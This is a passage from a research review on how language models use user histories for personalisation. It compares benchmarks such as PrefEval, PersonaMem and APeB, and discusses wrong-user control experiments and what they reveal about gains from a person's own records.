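| Age | – → 0.145 | 0.826 → 0.853 | 0.882 → 0.916 |

With prompting, history helped on three document tasks and hurt on three, by 0.9 to 1.9 points each. Most authors in the stance data have no earlier tweets, so some of the gain there may come from the different wording of the prompt. Cutting the history to 250 words worked about as well as including all of it (60.95 on business reviews and 61.10 on electronics). Adding the rating that went with each earlier review lowered the electronics score to 56.44, well below the score with no history, even though the ratings should have shown the model how generous the reviewer was. The researchers tried only a few simple prompts on one fairly small model, so these results are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with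 the same texts.

With the frozen model, history hurt performance on all six document tasks and improved it on both person-level tasks. One possible reason for the drop on document tasks is that the classifier receives only the model's vector for the last token of the review. When other reviews come first, this vector may mix their content with the content of the review being rated, and a simple classifier can't easily separate the two.

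History helped most clearly in fine-tuning, where it added 3.4 to 3.9 points on three of the review tasks and 1.1 on movies. The gain on business reviews fell from 3.4 points to about 2.5 with two other random seeds. Scores on stance and sentiment did not improve, but these datasets are a poor test because at least half of the authors in each have only one text and therefore no history.

### What training on grouped text added

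The researchers also trained a version of Llama, called HU-Llama, on the HuLM task before using it on the eight tasks. They collected 889 million tokens by 117,656 authors from Amazon, Reddit, Twitter, Stack Exchange, blogs and books. They joined each author's texts into sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, in time order where dates were available. HU-Llama has no separate user state like HaRT's, so the earlier texts come first in the input. The researchers trained only about 0.17% of the weights, using a LoRA adapter that they then merged into the model.

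Any further training on reviews and tweets might improve a model's performance on them, so Soni and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same corpus, one document at a time, as a control. The table compares the three models with their weights frozen, again first without history and then with it.

| Task | Original Llama | Trained on single documents | HU-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 57.99 → 55.06 | 58.31 → 55.43 | 58.99 → 58.48 |
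| Business reviews | 65.99 → 63.37 | 65.64 → 63.57 | 66.15 → 66.80 |
| Book reviews | 59.90 → 57.80 | 61.18 → 59.36 | 61.15 → 61.88 |
| Electronics reviews | 59.06 → 57.61 | 60.22 → 57.54 | 60.15 → 60.93 |
| Stance | 64.29 → 62.96 | 69.25 → 66.37 | 68.21 → 67.08 |
| Sentiment | 62.01 → 61.40 | 63.17 → 62.38 | 62.72 → 62.93 |
| Occupation | 47.48 → 53.59 | 50.61 → 54.01 | 47.38 → 54.73 |
| Age | 0.826 → 0.853 | 0.835 → 0.855 | 0.839 → 0.858 |

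The paper emphasises that HU-Llama with history beats the original Llama without it on all eight tasks. Part of that gain comes from ordinary training on the corpus. On book reviews, the score rose by 2.0 points, and training on single documents without history accounted for 1.3 of them. On stance and sentiment, the model trained on single documents did better without history than HU-Llama did with it.

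Grouped training changed how the model responded to history. The original Llama lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on the review tasks when given the author's other reviews. HU-Llama lost 0.5 on movies and gained 0.7 to 0.8 on the other three. The main effect on the document tasks was therefore to remove most of the harm from adding history, and the remaining benefit was small.

Even this effect may come from practice with long inputs rather than from grouping text by author. HU-Llama trained on long sequences of many documents, while the control model saw at most 200 tokens at a time. A control trained on equally long sequences of texts by different authors would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. It also didn't test the eight tasks with another user's history in place of the correct one.

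After fine-tuning, grouped training made even less difference to the reviews. With history, HU-Llama scored 0.2 points higher than the original Llama on books but 0.5 to 1.0 points lower on the other three review tasks. Fine-tuning the original model with history, without any HuLM training, therefore gave most of the benefit. Some of that benefit overlaps with what a model can learn from the corpus without grouping. Adding history during fine-tuning raised the original Llama's scores by 3.9 points on books and 3.6 on electronics, but raised those of the model already trained on single documents by only 1.7 points on each.

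The occupation results show that a single training run can mislead. The paper says fine-tuning with history improved six of the eight tasks, but in the main results it improved only five for the original Llama. That model's occupation score barely changed (52.45 without history and 52.28 with it), and only HU-Llama did better, with 57.50. With the two other random seeds, history raised the original Llama's score by about 5 points, from 50.71 to 55.65 and from 50.21 to 55.34. So history probably helps on this task, and the main run was unlucky. But in those two runs, HU-Llama's advantage over the original Llama with history was only 1.1 and 0.5 points, down from 5.2 in the main run. The blogs in the training corpus also come from the same collection as the occupation and age tasks, so HU-Llama had probably trained on posts by some of the test bloggers, though not on their labels.

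### When history misleads the model

Soni and colleagues also checked individual predictions to see what the history had changed. One Yelp reviewer joked that eating two of a restaurant's deep-fried, bacon-wrapped hot dogs would send you to the emergency room. The fine-tuned model predicted the lowest rating without history, but correctly predicted the highest when it was given the reviewer's other reviews, which included similar comic exaggeration.

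In another case, a customer who had never eaten Chinese food wrote that every order from one restaurant tasted as if the kitchen had cooked it just for them. The model without history correctly predicted the highest rating. The model with history predicted the second-lowest, apparently because most of the customer's other reviews were complaints about a smelly kitchen, a restaurant without refried beans and an overpriced cash machine. The researchers suggest that future systems retrieve only relevant earlier texts instead of including them all.

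## How well strong models use preferences found in long histories

Most of the models discussed so far were small enough for researchers to train, and most of the tasks involved predicting something the user had written or chosen. Chatbot users want answers that suit them, and these usually come from a strong general model that has access to their history but wasn't trained on it.

Suppose a user once said "I don't like jazz" and now asks what to do in New Orleans. The model has to recall the preference and apply it to a request that doesn't mention music. If the user had only turned down every jazz concert the model suggested, the model would first have to infer the preference. A model can succeed at one of these steps and fail at another, so it helps to test them separately.

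### Recalling and applying a stated preference

The jazz example comes from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a benchmark called PrefEval. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later question, on 20 everyday topics. An ordinary good answer to the question would probably go against the preference, as a list of jazz clubs would. The researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. An LLM judge then checked whether the answer was helpful and respected the preference.

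The table shows how often models from 2024 succeeded when travellers asked about restaurants. The reminder is a single sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

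After ten turns, Gemini could evidently recall the preference but rarely applied it without a reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder was enough only for o1-preview. These scores are now out of date, but they show that recall and application can fail separately.

Two further results suggest that whether a model applies a preference depends partly on its general tendency to follow preferences. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the user's first preference more often when the user also stated others, even unrelated ones. After fine-tuning on 80% of the topics, Mistral-7B followed preferences on the remaining topics better than it did with retrieval.

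### Inferring a preference from ordinary requests

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced another benchmark, PersonaMem, with 20 invented users and about 6,000 questions. Some questions test recall of facts the user shared, while others require an answer suited to a new situation after the user's preferences have changed.

The second version, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), focuses on unstated preferences. Its 1,000 invented users mostly reveal their tastes while asking for something else, such as help polishing an email that happens to mention what they eat. Later, the model has to choose among four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user. GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, chose correctly 45.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

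Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations did not significantly improve results, so finding the clues was not the main difficulty. The models also seemed to guess preferences from stereotypes. Across the OpenAI models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that went against the stereotype. Accuracy fell to 17.5% when the models had to distinguish the user's own preferences from someone else's, such as one in a message the user had pasted in.

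Jiang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to keep a written memory of each user. The model reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites the memory after each one:

Mᵢ = f(Cᵢ, Mᵢ₋₁)

Here Cᵢ is the current chunk, Mᵢ₋₁ is the previous memory, and f is the language model. The memory can't exceed 2,048 tokens, and the model answers from it alone. Reinforcement learning rewards memories that lead to good answers. The model trained this way scored 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for the same model trained to read the whole history. Both versions beat GPT-5-Chat, but the small model had trained on 18,000 questions produced in the same way as the test questions, so some of its lead may come from adapting to the task.

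### Inferring a preferred style from two messages

People rarely say how they want a chatbot to write. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether a system could infer this from two of a user's messages without relying on stereotypes. In their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, each invented user has a trait that shows in their writing, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. The benchmark links traits to preferences at random. Enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid a casual tone in another. The preferences of user u are

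pᵤ = C aᵤ

where aᵤ lists the user's traits and C is the random table of links. An answer y then scores

r = Σ pᵤ,ⱼ × Jⱼ(y)

where Jⱼ(y) is an LLM judge's rating of how strongly the answer shows style j. Each entry in C is as likely to be positive as negative. If the judge overrates gentle answers, for instance, this raises the score for some users and lowers it for others. Over many random tables, a system that ignores the user's messages therefore averages zero.

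The most successful method, routing, separates inferring the preference from writing the answer:

1. For each of 4,000 training users and each of ten styles, generate one answer that follows the style and one that avoids it.
2. Have the simulated user score both, and label the user with the style that makes the biggest difference and the direction they prefer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict this label from the user's messages.
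4. For a new user, turn the predicted label into an instruction such as "be persuasive" and add it to the prompt.

The competing method finds the three training users whose writing style is most like the new user's and puts summaries of those users' preferences into the prompt. The table shows how much each method raised the score over the same model's ordinary answers.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
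|---|---|---|
| Retrieved summaries | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Routing | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| Routing with the user's true preference | 1.00 | 1.93 |

On Qwen, routing gained more than four times as much as retrieved summaries. Routing's classifier learns the links from all the training users, and the language model only has to follow one plain instruction. With retrieved summaries, the language model has to infer the preference from three people, who may not share the new user's trait. Increasing the training users from 500 to 4,000 raised routing's gain from 0.38 to 1.11, but the summaries' gain only from 0.16 to 0.26.

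The test suits routing in some ways. Each user has one main preference, drawn from a list of styles given to the system in advance, although routing kept its lead when users had two traits (0.71 against 0.17). The random links also prevent the language model from using general knowledge about people to interpret the summaries, so the lead could be smaller with real users.

Inferring preferences is still the weak point, since Qwen gained 1.93 when it received the true preference (last row of the table). Routing's gain rose to 1.50 when it had four messages of evidence about the user instead of two. However, routing lowered Qwen's accuracy from 81.0% to 70.5% on a test of truthfulness and from 92.9% to 78.8% on a test of age bias.

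### Models from 2026 with a month of activity

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on 27 tasks with much longer histories. Each of the 200 users is a composite, sampled from the pooled social media activity of about ten real people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 then generated the composite users' profiles, posts, messages and chatbot conversations. The histories each cover 30 days and average about 400,000 tokens.

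The best overall score was 53.7%, by Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the history. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the whole history in its prompt. The results varied greatly with what the model had to do:

- Users sometimes told the system to show more or less of a topic. In ranking posts up to a week later, the eight combinations of model and method scored between 72.6 and 77.5 out of 100.
- When the model had to predict which post a user would engage with next, the scores were between 25.2 and 35.3.
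- When the right posts served a motive that the user had never stated, the scores were between 5.8 and 24.2.

All three use the same measure, which gives more credit when the right posts rank higher in the top five. GPT-5.5 inferred most of the motives used in the last result from the activity logs, so a low score may partly mean that it inferred them wrongly.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.5 the history in four ways. One was a written memory, a profile that the model updates as it reads. Another was Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves short stored facts.

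| Form of the history | Tokens per request | All tasks | Chatbot answers | Changed preferences | Finding a half-remembered post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 417,200 | 53.4% | 46.6% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| Written memory | 5,300 | 49.4% | 57.7% | 79.7% | 6.2% |
| Facts retrieved by Mem0 | 3,600 | 48.8% | 53.7% | 56.9% | 25.7% |
| Search tools | 131,600 | 53.2% | 52.0% | 67.9% | 55.6% |

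For chatbot answers, a short profile worked better than the whole history and was about one-eightieth as long, but it loses details such as the wording of a particular post. A retrieved fact can match the request and still be out of date. Mem0 used expired preferences in 51.4% of cases, compared with 25.7% for the written memory.

Using preferences well also means leaving them out when they don't belong in an answer. In a test with sensitive events in the history, such as a divorce, Gemini-3.5-Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of answers when it had the whole history, but in only 6.5% when it had a written memory. But GPT-5.5's average score on three tests of restraint fell from 75.4% with the whole history to 71.0% with a memory.

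All of these models received some form of history, so the scores don't show how much the history helped. *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) compared answers with and without personal context, using questions about arts, lifestyle and society that call for long answers. Personal context improved results by up to 39%, though this figure may not hold for newer models.

### Predicting what real shoppers bought

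PrefEval, the first two versions of PersonaMem and APM all use invented users, and PersonaMem-v3 adds invented details to its composites. This makes answers easier to score, because the researchers know each user's preference. It can also make the task easier for the model, because the researchers can ensure that the history contains a clue, whereas a real person's choice may depend on something not recorded in any log. For PersonaMem-v2, an automatic check kept about 30% of the generated questions and removed any where a wrong option also fitted the user.

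*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses real records from a video platform with a shop. In each of its 5,648 cases, a user searched at least twice, viewed at least ten products or videos, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The model receives records from the previous 60 days, one of the searches, and the products the user viewed, about 14 on average. It must pick the one the user bought. Choosing at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

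The test uses two searches from each case. The first relevant one is often vague, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and the last one is specific, such as "oversized long-sleeve". The table shows how often the model ranked the purchased product first, without history and with 60 records. UniSAR is a smaller model trained on past searches and purchases.

| Model | Vague, no history | Vague, history | Specific, no history | Specific, history |
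|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |

History helped the language models less on vague searches, where it was most needed. UniSAR gained much more from history than the language models did, and it slightly outperformed GPT-5.2 on vague searches. The newer GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2, scoring 25.4% on vague searches and 37.2% on specific ones.

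When Yang and colleagues used random products from the dataset as the alternatives, instead of products the user had viewed, GPT-5.2's accuracy on vague searches rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. A test with unrelated alternatives therefore mostly measures whether the model can match a product to a search.

Some purchases may be impossible to predict from these records. In a sample of 100 cases, human evaluators picked the right product for 34% of vague searches, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. For specific searches, the figures were 40% and 38%. The model therefore has some room to improve on vague searches, but even the human evaluators missed most of the purchases.

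### Does a larger model personalise better?

To test the effect of size, Yang and colleagues gave five Qwen models the same 500 cases with the same histories:

| Model | Vague search | Specific search | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.2% | 26.1% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.9% | 28.8% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20.6% | 31.9% | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4% | 33.9% | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8% | 35.9% | 13.1 |

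Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of search, but their accuracy rose about twice as much on specific searches as on vague ones, widening the gap. The size comparison didn't test models without user history, so the gains may come from a better understanding of products rather than of users. Newer models didn't close the gap either. GPT-5.5 scored almost the same as GPT-4o, released in 2024, which scored 24.9% on vague searches and 37.0% on specific ones.

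The APM results suggest that stronger models are better at applying a preference they are given. When Spohn and colleagues put the true preference in the prompt, Qwen-3.5-27B gained almost twice as much as Llama-3.1-8B. The models come from different families, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Do more reasoning steps and tools help?

The APeB study also tested two kinds of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching through the user's history and product details. Deerflow splits the work into planning, research and a final report. On vague searches, average accuracy across eight models was 23.9% with a single prompt, 25.5% with ReAct and 22.8% with Deerflow. Seven of the eight models did worse with Deerflow than with a single prompt.

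Tools helped more when the goal was clear. With ReAct, GPT-5.5's score rose from 37.2% to 43.2% on specific searches, but only from 25.4% to 26.6% on vague ones. More reasoning time without tools made no real difference (25.0% on vague searches).

The agents' searches seem to be part of the problem. For vague requests, LLM judges rated what ReAct found in the user's history 49 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 68 for what it found about the products. Searching for too long is an unlikely cause, because only 13.6% of runs went beyond the first round. A much simpler method did as well as ReAct, raising average accuracy to 25.6%. GPT-4.1 first rewrote the vague search using the user's history, and the model then answered in a single step.

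Reasoning may help more when the history is certain to contain evidence of the relevant preference. Each question in PersonaMem-v2 depends on a preference revealed somewhere in the conversations, and the reasoning models GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were among the best performers.

Search tools help most when there is something definite to find. In PersonaMem-v3, they raised GPT-5.5's score for summarising a user's messages from 27.5% to 65.2%, but the score for predicting the next post a user would engage with rose only from 33.4 to 35.3.

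## Whether the gain comes from this user's own history

A model can score higher with a user's history without having learned anything about that user. Past records show the model what form an answer should take, such as a single tag from a permitted list, and they contain the vocabulary of the user's field. They also indicate which answers are likely. If a journalist's last six articles were about politics, for example, the next one probably is too. Records from another person who covers the same subjects could supply all of this.

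The mix of likely answers is a borderline case. A system can benefit from knowing that a journalist writes about politics, which is a fact about that journalist. But the history of any colleague on the politics desk contains the same information, so this gain doesn't require the journalist's own records.

### What each control measures

Researchers can test these explanations by changing or removing the history and measuring how far the score falls. Suppose a model has to assign a political journalist's latest article to a news category. There are five common comparisons:

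- Hidden history: a model trained with histories gets none at test time. The drop shows how much this model depends on a history, including any confusion caused by the absence of an input it has always had.
- Random user: the model gets the history of, say, a food writer. This is the usual wrong-user control. It changes the person and the subject together, so it can't show which of the two mattered.
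- Similar user: the model gets another political journalist's history. The subject stays roughly the same, so the drop is closer to the value of what is particular to this journalist.
- Composite: a program assembles a history from several other people's articles, chosen so that together they resemble the journalist's own. It can match the subject more closely than any one colleague's history, but it lacks the consistent habits of a single writer.
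- Trained no-history baseline: a second model trains and runs without any history. The gain over this model shows what a developer gets from using histories at all.

The last comparison needs an extra training run, while the others can reuse one trained model.

### The news categorisation test

In November 2026, Romanova and colleagues ran all five comparisons on LaMP-2N, the old news version of LaMP's second task. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with frozen weights. A trained network condensed six of a journalist's past articles into eight vectors, taking the new article into account. The model received these vectors as a soft prompt and through cross-attention in nine of its layers. The histories contained the text of the articles but not their categories. The researchers trained the system three times with different random seeds and tested it on 1,605 articles by 323 journalists.

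To find similar users, they turned each journalist's history into an average vector and paired the journalists to maximise the pairs' total similarity. Random pairs averaged 0.834 and similar pairs 0.900, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For each composite, a program picked six articles by other people, each time adding the one that brought the average closest to the target. The composites reached 0.948.

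| What the model received | Accuracy | Lead of the user's own history, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own history | 79.36% | – |
| Composite matched on categories too | 78.44% | 0.9 |
| Composite | 78.19% | 1.2 |
| Nothing, after training without history | 77.09% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's history | 75.78% | 3.6 |
| Nothing, after training with history | 74.54% | 4.8 |
| A random user's history | 69.24% | 10.1 |

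The same system therefore appears to gain 10.1 points from personal history (79.36 − 69.24), 4.8 points (79.36 − 74.54) or 2.3 points (79.36 − 77.09), depending on the comparison. The 2.3-point gain is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to use histories, because the alternative is a model trained to work without them.

The larger figures include harm done by the control itself. Hiding the history from a model trained with one left it 2.6 points below the trained no-history baseline. A random user's history left it 7.9 points below that baseline, so harm from the wrong history accounts for more than three-quarters of the 10.1-point gap between using the user's own history and a random user's.

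The 2.3-point gain was similar in all three runs (2.1, 2.1 and 2.6). But retraining a simpler version of the system with the same seed changed its accuracy by one point, so small differences between separately trained models call for some caution. Answer format doesn't explain the gaps, since at least 99.6% of answers in every row of the table were valid categories.

### The same exaggeration in long answers

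The LaMP-QA benchmark has the same problem. Salemi and Zamani gave three models either no history, past questions retrieved from a random user, or past questions retrieved from the asker. An LLM judge scored how well each answer covered the points the asker described in the original post, which the models didn't see. The last column shows results when a second model first used the history to predict those points.

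| Model | No history | Random user's | Asker's own | Asker's own, with predicted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.097 higher with the asker's own history than with a random user's, but only 0.003 higher than with no history. A paper that reported only the first comparison would make a negligible gain look large.

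Salemi and Zamani report an improvement of up to 39%, which Gemma achieved with predicted points. Retrieval alone improved Gemma's score by 22%, Qwen's by 3% and GPT-4o-mini's by less than 1%. The model that predicts the points was trained on the benchmark's questions, so it had learned what askers generally want. The comparison doesn't include a version that predicts the points without a history, so some of the 39% may come from adapting to the task rather than from the user's history.

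### How much the category labels explain

Romanova and colleagues next replaced the articles in each history with their six category labels. Accuracy was 76.7% with the user's own labels and about 68% with a random user's. This 8.7-point gap is 86% of the gap between the user's own full history and a random user's, even though the system had never trained on bare labels. Most of the penalty for a random user's history can therefore arise even when the history contains nothing about how the journalist writes. The user's own labels were no better than the trained no-history baseline, scoring 0.4 points lower.

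A breakdown of the test articles also suggests that the gain comes from the categories in the history. For the 850 articles whose correct category appeared among the journalist's six past articles, showing the model that history raised accuracy by 9.7 points compared with hiding it. For the other 755, showing it lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. When only the similar journalist had written in the correct category, using that journalist's history gave accuracy 4.6 points higher than using the journalist's own.

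However, the model was doing more than counting labels. Choosing the most frequent of the six labels each time would get 43.6% of articles right, less than the 47.6% from always choosing the most common category in the whole dataset. The labels seem to help when the model combines them with the text of the new article.

The category-matched composite pairs each article in the user's history with another person's article from the same category. The user's own history scored 0.9 points higher than this composite, but the difference may be due to chance. The interval based on the three training runs (−0.3 to 2.1) includes zero, although the interval computed by also resampling users (0.1 to 1.8) does not.

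The researchers also varied how many of the six articles they replaced. Swapping two for a random user's articles lowered performance by only 0.2 points, but swapping four lowered it by 4.5 points and swapping all six by 10.1. A few records from another user evidently do little harm as long as most of the history has the right subject matter.

### Users the model has not seen

All 323 journalists also occur in the training data, so the model could have learned their usual categories during training and used the history mainly to recognise who was writing. Knowing those categories would help, because guessing each journalist's most frequent category in the training data, without looking at the new article, is right 67.5% of the time.

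To test this explanation, the researchers divided the journalists into two groups, trained on one group at a time and tested on both. They did this with three seeds. The table shows by how many points the user's own history beat each replacement.

| Replacement | Users seen in training | Unseen users | 95% interval, unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random user's history | 11.0 | 7.9 | 5.4 to 10.4 |
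| Hidden history | 3.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Similar user's history | 3.2 | 0.65 | −1.1 to 2.2 |
| Composite | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 to 1.5 |
| Composite matched on categories | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

For unseen users, the usual wrong-user control still shows a large effect of 7.9 points. But their own history has no clear advantage over a similar user's, or even over no history, though the intervals are consistent with a benefit of up to about two points. A baseline trained without history might have done even better than the model with its history hidden, but the researchers didn't train one for these groups. Each model was also trained on only half of the journalists, and training on more people might make a model better at using a new user's history.

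Another experiment supports the idea that a history can serve to identify the user. The researchers replaced each journalist's history with that of a similar colleague, and kept the same replacement throughout training. Accuracy was 78.9%, close to the 79.4% achieved with the correct histories. When these models were given the journalists' own histories at test time, accuracy fell to 76.1%. The model may have learned to recognise each journalist by the borrowed history, or it may have adjusted to what the borrowed histories contained. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

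A small test on the current movie-tagging task gave a similar result. On 692 questions from unseen users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 50.3% with a composite and 49.6% with a random user's. Hiding the history lowered it to 45.1%. Having a history therefore helped this model, but it made no visible difference whose history it was. However, this was a single training run, again without a baseline trained without history. The similar-user and composite replacements were also extremely close to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.977 and 0.994.

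### Other tasks and other models

On four other LaMP tasks, the researchers found almost no difference between using the user's own history, a random user's history and no history. The table gives the mean error in stars for ratings and ROUGE-1 for the last two rows.

| Task | Own history | Hidden | Random user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 67.1% | 67.6% | 67.0% |
| Ratings | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
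| Headlines | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.186 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.501 | 0.497 | 0.501 |

These differences are about as large as those between training runs. The histories may still contain personal information that the system failed to use. In the tests of written summaries, for instance, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B gained a great deal on citations from 15 raw records. Compressing six records into eight vectors may lose the details that a citation depends on.

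The news result, at least, doesn't depend on the compression. Romanova and colleagues also put the same histories into the prompt as ordinary text, with no training. Accuracy was 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. A trained system built on the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B gave the same order, with the user's own history 4.5 points ahead of a similar user's. As in the main test, though, the trained system had already seen these journalists during training.

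The study is narrow. It mainly tests a task that LaMP has withdrawn, its largest model has three billion weights, and it uses at most six articles from each journalist's history, although journalists in this benchmark often have hundreds. A longer history could reveal habits that don't show up in six articles. About five test articles per journalist are also too few to tell whether a few people benefit much more than the rest. The top tenth of users appeared to account for half the total effect, but chance would produce nearly the same concentration if everyone benefited equally.

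### Evidence that the user's own records do matter

An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Understanding the Role of User Profile in the Personalization*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned FlanT5-base on six LaMP tasks and added one record to each prompt. They took the record from either the user's own history or other people's histories, and selected it either at random or for its relevance to the request.

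Relevant records from other people improved results on movie tagging and scholarly title generation compared with no records, but worsened them on the other four tasks. Relevant records from the user's own history improved results on almost every task, and did better than records that were only relevant or only the user's own. Wu and colleagues conclude that personal information matters more than topical similarity, and that similarity helps only when combined with personal information.

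This test improves on the main news test in one way, because LaMP's split by user kept the test users out of the training data. But it doesn't hold the topic fixed. The system retrieved other people's records from a random sample about as large as an average user's history. A political journalist's own history is full of political articles, while a random sample covers many subjects, so the best match in the sample was probably less relevant. The advantage of the user's own records may therefore come partly from topical similarity, which the researchers meant to separate out.

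*Less Is Personal* tested Qwen3.5-9B with other people's records in place of the user's own. Records from random users gave about 30% of the gain in log-probability that the user's own records gave, and closely matched records gave nearly 60%. About 40% of the gain in this test therefore depended on the user's own records. However, an index of answer quality fell only from 100 to 99.1 with the matched records. The comparison also left out the 12.5% of records for which the researchers found no adequate match.

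### Which parts of a record matter

For movie tags, ratings, headlines and scholarly titles, each record pairs an input, such as a film description, with the user's response, such as a tag. Wu and colleagues also combined inputs from one set of records with responses from another, so that some prompts contained the user's real responses next to the wrong inputs.

Using the user's own responses instead of other people's clearly improved the scores, while better-chosen inputs made little difference. The inputs and responses also didn't need to be correctly paired. For scholarly titles, randomly chosen records with the correct pairing had a ROUGE score of 0.421, while the mismatched combinations the paper compares them with scored 0.428 to 0.445. Ratings were the exception, since a list of star ratings means little without the reviews they refer to.

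Leaving out the inputs also makes room for more records. With responses alone, F1 on movie tags rose from 0.571 to 0.626, and ROUGE-1 on headlines rose from 0.182 to 0.188. For movies, the prompt then contains only the tags the user has given, not the films they were for. Like the category labels in the news test, it mainly shows how often the user chooses each answer.

*Less Is Personal* gives some evidence that the pairing between each record's content and the user's response does matter. Breaking that pairing reduced the gain in log-probability from 0.041 to 0.018 per token. The model was much larger and had no training on the tasks, so it may have relied more on complete examples.

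The order of the records had a smaller effect. Putting the most relevant records first gave a ROUGE-1 of 0.161 on headlines, and putting them last gave 0.152. Wu and colleagues conclude that a record near the start of the prompt has more influence. But the model could read only 512 tokens, so some of the most relevant records may have been cut off when they came last.

### Swapping both the summary and the adapter

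The right news category or movie tag depends heavily on what the article or movie is about. *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) uses a task where the topic helps much less. On Reddit's Change My View forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The model is given a post with ten replies and has to find the one the poster marked. All ten replies are about the same post, so knowing which topics interest the poster helps little, and the model has to infer what persuades them.

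The PRIME system trains a LoRA adapter on each author's history, has the adapted model write a summary of the author, and teaches it to reason about the author before it answers. It raised the average of four ranking measures from 26.6 to 34.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.9 to 32.3 for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers then replaced each author's summary and adapter with those of another author, at four levels of similarity based on what the authors had posted. Every replacement lowered the score, and those from the most similar authors lowered it most. Replacements from dissimilar authors still beat the model without personalisation.

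Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who post about the same things can be convinced by very different arguments, so a similar author's adapter leads the model to apply the wrong preferences with confidence. A very different author's adapter is barely relevant to the post, so the model relies on general knowledge. This would also explain why the news test had the opposite result, since the answers in that task are article categories and similar journalists write in the same ones.

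The swap is good evidence that PRIME's summaries and adapters contain something individual, though it covers only 133 posts by 41 authors. It is weaker evidence of how much they help. The baseline had no training on the task, whereas even a dissimilar author's adapter can teach the model how the task works. The researchers attribute that adapter's lead over the baseline to the reasoning step, which is not personal either. They also kept only posts on which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had done badly without history. These two models' scores without history are therefore unusually low, so any change to the models looks more effective.

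### How a private adapter can beat a random user's

In the wrong-user control in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, training on someone else's films removed nearly all of the adapters' overall gain on movie tags. This seems to conflict with the news test, where an unseen user's own history had no clear advantage over a similar user's. Both results can be true because the two tests compare the user's own records with different things.

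Let s be the benefit of information that similar users' histories also contain, i the benefit of information found only in this person's history, and m the harm done by a misleading history. Then, roughly:

own history − no history = s + i

own history − random user's history = s + i + m

own history − similar user's history = i

If s is 8 points, i is 0 and m is 2, the user's own history beats a random user's by 10 points but only ties with a similar user's. An adapter trained on the films of someone who favours the tag "dark comedy" could beat a random user's adapter merely by making the right tags more likely. A similar user's adapter might then do just as well, but the smartphone study didn't test one.

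The distinction is less clear with real histories. In the main news test, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the user's own history than with a similar user's, but only 2.3 points higher than the trained baseline with no history. The similar user's history therefore left the model 1.3 points below that baseline, so it must have misled the model to some extent too.

An adapter always trains on its own user, so that user is like the journalists seen in training, whose own histories did beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. The movie adapters also had more to learn from, because they trained on films together with the user's tags, whereas the news system read six articles without their categories. The task matters too, since the phone study's adapters barely helped on news categories.

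Some of what an adapter learns may still be specific to its user, as Sui and colleagues' analysis of separately trained adapters suggested. To measure how much this helps the user, a study would have to compare the user's own adapter with a similar user's adapter and with a model trained on the task without any user history. PRIME made only the first comparison.

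## What people think of personalised answers, and the errors they contain

Most of the scores so far don't show whether people prefer personalised answers to ordinary ones. This is hard to test for chatbots because their answers can be good in many ways, and researchers often rely on invented users and LLM judges. Researchers who asked people instead found smaller benefits. Others have found that a user's history can introduce errors into answers.

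### What models infer from real conversations

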